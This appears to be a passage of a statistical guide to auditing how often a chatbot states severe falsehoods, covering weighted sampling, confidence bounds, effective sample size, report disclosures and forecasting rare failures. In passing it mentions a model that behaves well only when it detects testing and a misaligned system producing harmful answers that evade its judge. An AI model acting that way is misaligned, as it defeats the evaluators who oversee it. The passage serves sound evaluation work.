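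Finding 25 severe falsehoods in 5,000 labels from the flagged group gives an interval of 0.30% to 0.77% for that group's rate. The group makes up 2% of real use, so it contributes 0.6 to 1.5 severe falsehoods per 10,000. The unflagged sample contained none, but that group could still contribute up to 8.6 per 10,000, so the overall interval is 0.6 to about 10. This is much wider than 0.6 to 1.4, but it contains the true rate in at least 95% of audits whatever the two groups' rates are.

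If each query has its own weight, the auditor can sort the queries into bands by weight before sampling and treat each band as a group. Applying a band's largest weight to all its positives gives a safe upper limit. The auditor should use few bands, because each band that yields no positives adds an allowance for undetected falsehoods. Splitting the unflagged group into five equal bands with 1,000 labels each would make its upper limit nearly seven times as high.

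Resampling, or the bootstrap, is more flexible. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. After repeating this thousands of times, the auditor reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Pinterest uses this method because the results are more robust to very uneven weights. But resampling can't create a positive in a group that has none, so for the typical result in the example it gives about the same narrow interval as the normal approximation. If the auditor had found one unflagged case, the interval would be about 0.7 to 7 per 10,000.

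The resampling has to match the way the auditor drew the sample. If the design fixed the number of labels in each group, the auditor should resample within groups. If some answers come from the same conversation, the auditor should resample whole conversations, because errors within a conversation may be related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers for the same reason. It also draws new values for the classifier's error rates each time, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about them, and Fiedler likewise resamples the test and calibration sets separately.

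### Simulating the audit to test the interval

Before collecting any labels, the auditor can test an interval by assuming a set of true rates, simulating a few thousand audits with the planned design and counting how often the interval contains the true rate. With 2,000 simulated audits, the measured coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The auditor should repeat the simulation with pessimistic assumptions, including a much higher unflagged rate and some labelling errors, because the normal interval in the example looks acceptable until the unflagged rate rises.

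Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals, which used the normal approximation, against a reference rate calculated from a billion resampled results. For each setting, they drew 100 sample sets and kept the setting if at least 98 of the intervals contained the reference. This check is fairly coarse, because an interval with a true coverage of only 95% would pass it 12% of the time. The normal approximation suited their tests because most estimates had relative standard errors of around 1%, which requires thousands of failures. When they found no failures in a million runs, they switched to an exact bound of 5.3 per million.

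### Why effective sample size misleads

Auditors often summarise the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted labels that would supposedly be as informative. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the even split, the variance is 4.7 times lower than a random sample's, so its 10,000 labels give the same precision as about 47,000 random ones. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 19,216, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 5,204. That figure wrongly suggests that the design wasted almost half the labels.

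| Design | Kish's effective sample size | Random labels with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Even split | 5,204 | 47,300 |
| Square-root rule | 7,143 | 53,900 |
| Proportional rule | 929 | 10,000 |

Kish's formula for effective sample size uses only the weights and assumes they are unrelated to the thing being measured. That would be true of the share of messages sent on a Tuesday, but severe falsehoods are concentrated where the weights are small, which is why oversampling works. Dobi and colleagues use the effective sample size in a rough planning formula for the interval's width when weights don't vary too much. In the example, that formula would give a relative standard error of 132% for the even split, when the true figure is 44%.

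The effective sample size can also fail to reflect a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score in their simulation less accurate, the interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and by 63% under severe deterioration. Yet the effective sample size stayed at 43% of the labels in the moderate case and rose to 49% in the severe one. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of positives.

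A better measure for rare events is the effective number of positives, (Σ w y)² / Σ w² y, which uses only the weights of the positives. With the example's expected counts, it is 5.2 for the even split and 1.1 for a random sample. For the even split, 1/√5.2 gives the correct relative standard error of 44%. But an auditor who found 25 flagged cases and no unflagged ones would get an effective number of 25, which implies an error of only 20%. The auditor should therefore also calculate the effective number from assumed rates, including some that are higher than expected for the unflagged group.

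### What an audit report should disclose

Fiedler offers a seven-point checklist for evaluations that use a model as judge. Among other things, it asks whether the result is corrected, how the researchers measured the judge's errors and what kinds of randomness the interval covers. An audit with unequal weights needs further details. Pinterest stores every sampled item with its weight, its label and the versions of the prompt and model, so that staff can trace any published figure. A chatbot auditor could keep the same records for an independent reviewer and publish the following:

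- The target population, with its dates and exclusions, and the number of queries that the auditor dropped or could not score.
- The severity threshold, with examples, and the date on which the auditor fixed it.
- Whether labellers judged logged answers or new ones, and any differences between the test conditions and the live product.
- How the auditor built the risk score and chose the sampling probabilities, including the sampling floor, the largest weight and any changes between rounds.
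- The number of labels and of severe falsehoods in each group, before weighting. "25 in 5,000 flagged answers and 0 in 5,000 unflagged answers" tells a reader more than "1 in 10,000".
- Who or what did the labelling, which references they used and how much of the conversation they saw.
- How many positives and negatives the auditor had rechecked in each group, and how many verdicts changed.
- The estimated sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the labellers, with intervals, and the estimate both with and without any correction for them.
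- The interval, the method behind it, and its coverage in simulations under both expected and pessimistic rates.
- Every finding that accounts for more than a tenth of the estimate, described in enough detail for another expert to judge it.
- How much one more finding in the most heavily weighted group would change the result. In the example, it would nearly triple the estimate.
- Any choice that the auditor made after seeing the labels.

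## Severe falsehoods among the queries sampled least

In the running example, an auditor who uses the even split will usually find no severe falsehoods in the unflagged group, but the group may still contain some. An audit can miss them because the design gives a dangerous query a very small chance of selection or none, because the query is missing from the sampling frame (the list from which the auditor draws), or because the labellers mark the false answer as sound.

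| Why the audit misses the falsehood | Effect on the estimate | What can reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of selection | Right on average, but usually too low and occasionally far too high | An upper bound for the group with no findings |
| No chance of selection | Too low on average | A check of the design before labelling |
| Missing from the sampling frame | Too low or too high | Only information from outside the frame |
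| Labellers can't recognise it | Too low on average under any design | Better references, or evidence that emerges later |

### Why an unbiased estimate usually comes out low

Suppose a group of queries contributes c to the true rate, and an audit finds m severe falsehoods in it on average. Because the estimate is right on average, each one found must add c/m to the estimate. If m is well below 1, most audits find nothing in the group and underestimate its contribution by c, while a few overestimate it by many times c. The unflagged group in the even split follows this pattern, so about two-thirds of audits using that split underestimate the true rate.

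The food preservation questions discussed earlier are a more extreme case. Under the square-root rule with no floor, only about one audit in 14,000 would find a severe falsehood among them. Those rare audits account for most of the 115% relative standard error, and estimates from the other audits vary as if it were 41%.

Simulating the audit may not reveal this. Even if the auditor included the food questions at their true rate, there would be an 87% chance that none of 2,000 simulated audits contained such a finding. The auditor should therefore also calculate the variance from the formula, which includes the rare case even if no simulated audit does.

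Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing estimators. Squared relative error, a common measure, is 1 for an estimate of zero, 81 for an estimate ten times too high, and 9,801 for one a hundred times too high. If the few very high estimates don't occur in the test runs, the measured error looks small. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of runs.

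The importance weights in the sample can't rule out missed failures either. In a toy example from the same paper, the proposal concentrates on one side of the region where failures occur. Most samples miss the other side, so the observed weights look much more even than the true weights are. The researchers warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", and that the effective sample size can stay high even when the true weights are arbitrarily uneven. They were writing about answers from an altered model, but the argument applies equally to queries.

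### What a clean unflagged group rules out

If 5,000 unflagged labels contain no severe falsehoods, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, an unflagged rate above about 3/5,000, or 6 per 10,000. The group makes up 98% of use, so it could still contribute up to 5.9 severe falsehoods per 10,000 answers. That is 60 times its true contribution and nearly six times the estimate that the auditor would report. (The corresponding limit in the previous section was 8.6, because that interval had to cover both groups at once.)

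Finding no severe falsehoods in the unflagged group reveals little about the overall rate, as the next table shows. In every row, an auditor who finds none there reports about 1 per 10,000.

| True unflagged rate | True overall rate, per 10,000 | Audits that find nothing in the unflagged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 22% |
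| 6 in 10,000 | 6.9 | 5% |

Oversampling flagged queries can't lower the bound, because it depends only on labels from unflagged queries. An auditor who spent all 10,000 labels on unflagged queries and found no severe falsehoods could claim only that the group contributes less than 2.9 per 10,000. Reducing that to 1 per 10,000 takes about 29,400 labels with no severe falsehoods, since 0.98 × 3/29,400 is about 1/10,000. At ten minutes per label, that is more than two and a half years of work for one expert. Even at the true rate of 1 in 100,000, a quarter of such attempts would find at least one severe falsehood and miss the target.

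### Queries with no chance of selection

A query may have no chance of selection because of a deliberate choice, for example when an auditor labels only the flagged group, or because of an accident, for example when a program skips very short messages. Collecting more labels the same way doesn't reduce the resulting bias.

The audit may also look more accurate than it is. An auditor who uses every label on flagged queries reports a relative standard error of 14%. If the rate of severe falsehoods among unflagged queries were ten times higher than in the example, the estimate would be half the true rate, but the reported error would still be 14%.

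Fortunately, the auditor can find this fault without labelling anything. A program can go through the sampling frame and list every message whose selection probability is zero. The weights provide a second check, because their average over many draws equals the share of real use that has some chance of selection:

E[w] = Σ q(x) × (p(x) / q(x)) = Σ p(x), summed over queries with q(x) above zero.

The average weight is 1 if the design covers every query and 0.02 if it covers only the flagged group. But with 10,000 random draws from the half-and-half proposal, the average varies by about 1% from one sample to the next, so the check would miss an omission of 0.1% of use. The average also doesn't measure how dangerous the omitted queries are.

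A sampling floor gives every message in the frame some chance of being sampled. This replaces the bias with noise, the problem discussed in the previous two sections.

### Queries missing from the sampling frame

A sampling floor can't help with queries missing from the sampling frame. Some are private, such as chats that the developer doesn't store. OpenAI's monthly sample of ChatGPT messages leaves out enterprise customers, so an audit built on it would miss queries from a hospital with an enterprise contract. Others haven't been asked yet, such as questions about a drug that no regulator has approved. Hostile users may also write queries after the audit that are designed to draw out false answers.

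If a share s of real use is missing from the frame, the true rate is

(1 − s) × rate in the frame + s × rate in the missing use.

Suppose the frame omits 5% of use, and that 5% produces severe falsehoods in 1 of every 1,000 answers. The true rate is then 0.95 × 1.098 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.54 per 10,000, while a perfect audit of the frame gives 1.098 per 10,000. If the missing use is harmless, the true rate is 1.04 and the audit is slightly too high. The auditor cannot tell from the sample which case holds. Limiting the claim to the population in the frame removes this bias, but the estimate then does not cover the missing use.

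Changes in the mix of familiar queries are easier to handle. If the auditor expects flagged queries to grow from 2% to 4% of use, they can reweight the same labels, using 0.08 for flagged queries and 1.92 for the rest. The 25 flagged findings then give an estimate of 2 per 10,000. This works as long as answers within each group stay as risky as before.

The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests covering queries that nobody can foresee by testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything a user might send. The Center is mainly worried about a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, but an auditor can also use the idea to bound the rate of severe falsehoods. If the wide distribution gives every query at least one-thousandth of its future share of use, the rate in future use can't exceed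 1,000 times the rate under the wide distribution.

To use that bound to show that the future rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to show that the rate under the wide distribution is at most 1 in 10 million. That takes about 30 million randomly sampled answers, all labeled free of severe falsehoods. The auditor also can't verify that the wide distribution covers future use.

### Falsehoods that labellers can't recognise

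Labellers may miss a falsehood because the reference work contains the same error, or because nobody yet knows that the claim is false. If they miss a fifth of the severe falsehoods for these reasons, estimates from audits of the example will average 0.88 per 10,000 instead of 1.098, and extra labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

Auditors can't measure this gap by planting known errors among the answers, because they can plant only errors that somebody recognises. Angell and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that evade the judge.

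The auditor can keep every labelled answer and recheck those on dangerous topics when references change. If a drug regulator lowers a maximum dose, a few answers previously labelled "sound" may turn out to be wrong. The auditor has to decide in advance whether an answer that matched the best guidance at the time counts as a falsehood. Either way, the rechecks give only a minimum for what the labellers missed.

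### Failures that no search can find

A better risk score can't always solve the problem of queries that are unlikely to be sampled. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an example of the failure, because a sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero, whatever its weights.

They illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen SHA-256 string. If "failure" means producing one particular string, no pilot round or gradient search will find a failing input. But the probability is easy to estimate, because SHA-256 strings have 256 binary digits. If the output behaves like a random string, each possible string has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

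An auditor can ignore an event that rare, but not a more common variant. Suppose a model states a severe falsehood whenever the hash of the query begins with 13 zeros in binary, which happens for 1 query in 8,192, or 1.2 per 10,000, close to the rate in the running example. A random sample would find these failures at that rate. But topic, length and wording don't predict them, and finding one failure doesn't help find another, so an auditor who didn't know the rule could gain nothing from oversampling.

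Nobody builds chatbots this way, but if chance events in training determine which obscure facts a model gets wrong, some of its errors may be nearly as hard to predict as those in the example. If such errors occurred at a low rate across all ordinary queries, those queries would resemble the example's unflagged group, and a better risk score would not lower the rate.

### Estimating without finding examples

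Wu and Hilton propose modeling the network's internal activations statistically and calculating how often they would lead to a failure, without having to observe one. Their main attempt uses the recombined activations described earlier, where independence between the two parts plays the same role as randomness in the hash calculation. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, but it did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

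Importance sampling did better in these tests, where it was possible to find failing inputs. The Alignment Research Center still prefers research on estimates calculated from activations, partly because it could reduce failures that nobody has found. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures that the search found, and an estimate calculated from activations would not have that limit.

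*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses a much simpler problem, calculating the average loss of wide networks of a basic type with random weights. Its method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling. The paper cites a broader conjecture that a method working from a network's structure can match or beat any other estimation procedure. However, a network with random weights hasn't learned any facts, so the result doesn't show how to estimate how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose.

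Severe falsehoods are also hard to define formally, because whether a stated drug dose is wrong depends on pharmacology as well as on the network. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a complicated failure by asking another model about the output, such as by asking GPT-4 whether some code contains a bug. An auditor could define a severe falsehood as an answer that a labelling model marks as one, but the estimate would then include that model's false alarms.

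### Keeping a random arm in every audit

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of ordinary queries in every audit and pool the results over time. The two-group design already includes such a sample in its 5,000 labels on unflagged queries. If each query has its own selection probability, the auditor needs a separate random sample, such as the 1,000 labels that a 10% sampling floor provides.

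Six even-split audits would yield 30,000 unflagged labels, enough to lower the bound to 1 per 10,000 if labellers found no severe falsehoods among them. At the example's rate, the chance of finding none is 74%. If labellers found one, the bound would be about 1.5 per 10,000. A random arm of 1,000 labels a month, about 980 of them unflagged, would take 30 months to reach a bound of 1 per 10,000, again if labellers found none.

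Pooling assumes that the unflagged rate doesn't rise from one audit to the next, but developers often update their models between audits. Suppose an update raises the unflagged rate to 3 in 10,000 just before the sixth audit. That audit would still have a 22% chance of finding no severe falsehoods, and the auditor would then report a bound of 1 per 10,000 when the unflagged group actually contributes 2.9. After a major update, the auditor should restart the count or state that the bound assumes the new version is no worse.

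### A second risk score

An auditor can also build a second risk score from different evidence and use it to search the unflagged group. If the original score relies on topic, the second could use disagreement between repeated answers or a probe of the model's activations.

Suppose the second score picks out 2% of the unflagged queries, and these contain half of that group's severe falsehoods. The failure rate among the selected queries is then 1 in 4,000. If the auditor moves 2,500 of the 5,000 labels for unflagged queries to this 2%, the chance of finding at least one severe falsehood outside the originally flagged group rises from 5% to 47%.

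The relative standard error stays at 44%. The remaining unflagged queries have half as many severe falsehoods but also half as many labels, so they contribute about as much variance as before. The upper bound on those queries' contribution rises to 11.5 per 10,000 if none of their 2,500 labeled answers contains a severe falsehood. The second score makes the auditor more likely to learn of a problem but doesn't help to rule one out.

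This assumes that the two scores miss different kinds of queries. If developers trained both on the same past errors, both may miss food preservation questions, and the second search would find nothing.

### Incident reports as a cross-check

Complaints, lawsuits and reports from doctors reach the auditor independently of the sampling design, so they can expose risky queries that the design rarely samples. For each confirmed incident, the auditor can look up how likely the design was to select the query. If many incidents involve queries that were very unlikely to be selected, the risk score probably underrates queries like these, and the auditor can raise their scores in the next audit.

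Incidents are harder to turn into a rate. In the example, unflagged queries produce 9% of the severe falsehoods, so about two of 20 incidents should involve them if users report all severe falsehoods equally often. If ten do, the excess could result from either an unflagged rate ten times higher than the auditor thought or users being ten times more likely to report falsehoods on ordinary subjects, where they notice them more easily.

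The total number of reports is also a weak check. If the model gave 100 million answers in the period, an estimate of 1 per 10,000 implies 10,000 severe falsehoods. Either 20 or 2,000 reports would be consistent with that, because most falsehoods go unreported. It would take more than 10,000 confirmed reports to show that the estimate was too low, and no number of reports could show that it was too high.

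### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the species caught exactly once. Applied to an audit, it estimates the share of severe falsehoods that belong to types the auditor hasn't yet found:

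unseen share ≈ (types found exactly once) / (all findings).

To see why, let πₜ be the share of severe falsehoods that belong to type t. The chance that exactly one of N findings is of that type is N πₜ (1 − πₜ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by N gives Σ πₜ (1 − πₜ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected share of severe falsehoods whose types N − 1 findings would miss. When N is large, the expected share missed by N findings is nearly the same.

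Suppose experts sort the 25 flagged findings into ten types, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms, and five types appear only once. The estimate is 5/25, so about 20% of the flagged group's severe falsehoods belong to unseen types. This figure depends on how finely the experts divide the types, ranging from zero if they put all 25 findings into one type to 100% if they treat each as unique.

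The Good–Turing estimate also requires the findings to be a random sample of the failures in question. The auditor can learn nothing from the flagged findings about failure types that occur only in unflagged queries, and if the unflagged group has no findings, its estimate is undefined (0/0).

Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, can estimate how many severe falsehoods labellers missed. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. An auditor can apply the same idea by having two labellers independently check the same answers. If the first finds n₁ severe falsehoods, the second finds n₂, and both find b of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / b. If each finds 20, with 16 in common, the estimate is 25. The two labellers found 24 between them, so they probably missed about one.

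The method assumes that the labellers work independently and that all falsehoods are about equally easy to catch. If both labellers use the same faulty reference and five more falsehoods match its errors, the true total is 30, but the estimate is still 25. The estimate therefore accounts for falsehoods that the labellers overlooked, but not for those that neither could recognise.

### Forecasting the worst queries

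Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries tested to those the test was too small to include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the failure probability r(x) of each test query, and then proceed as follows:

1. Convert each r into a score, −ln(−ln r), which rises as r rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and record what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each one.
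3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to find the score that 1 query in 100,000, say, would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel.

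For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each fail at least once per million attempts and the riskiest single query fails once per 10,000. Between those two points, −ln r falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the method, −ln r falls by another third for every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast failure rate is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

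Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computing, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

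The approach assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't help with queries missing from the sampling frame. The researchers note that hostile users may adapt to the model and that ordinary users may find new uses for it. They also warn that a line fitted to ten queries can change with which ten are in the sample, and that the test may be too small to reach the true tail. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

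For an auditor, the most serious risk is a separate cluster of failures. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 fails every time because the model has learned a wrong fact. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The line would then be based only on queries that fail occasionally, and in the example above it would forecast a failure probability of 1.7% for the riskiest query in 100,000, when the true probability is 100%.

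Measuring r(x) directly also takes too many labels: 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries would need 100,000, ten times the example's budget. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, they labeled them with a keyword search, which wouldn't identify a wrong dose.

### How wording moves the risk

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on the reworded harmful requests described earlier, 7,725 queries in all. They split the queries at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for later use. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n later queries exceeds τ is

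1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts matched the held-out queries well. But if the researchers split the data by wording rather than by request, as their description suggests, almost every request had at least one version in the evaluation set. The test then shows that the method can forecast failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting failures on new kinds of request. The researchers used the observed distribution without fitting a tail. Above the highest failure probability in the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1, so the forecast chance of a higher failure probability is zero.

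The same data show how a risk score could overlook a dangerous query. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest rewording. If users chose among the 25 rewordings equally often, the riskiest alone would raise the average to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the original's. These were harmful requests, and nobody has shown that factual questions vary as much. If they do, a score based on exact wording could put one version of a dosage question in the flagged group and a more dangerous version in the unflagged group. A score based on topic would give both the same chance of selection.
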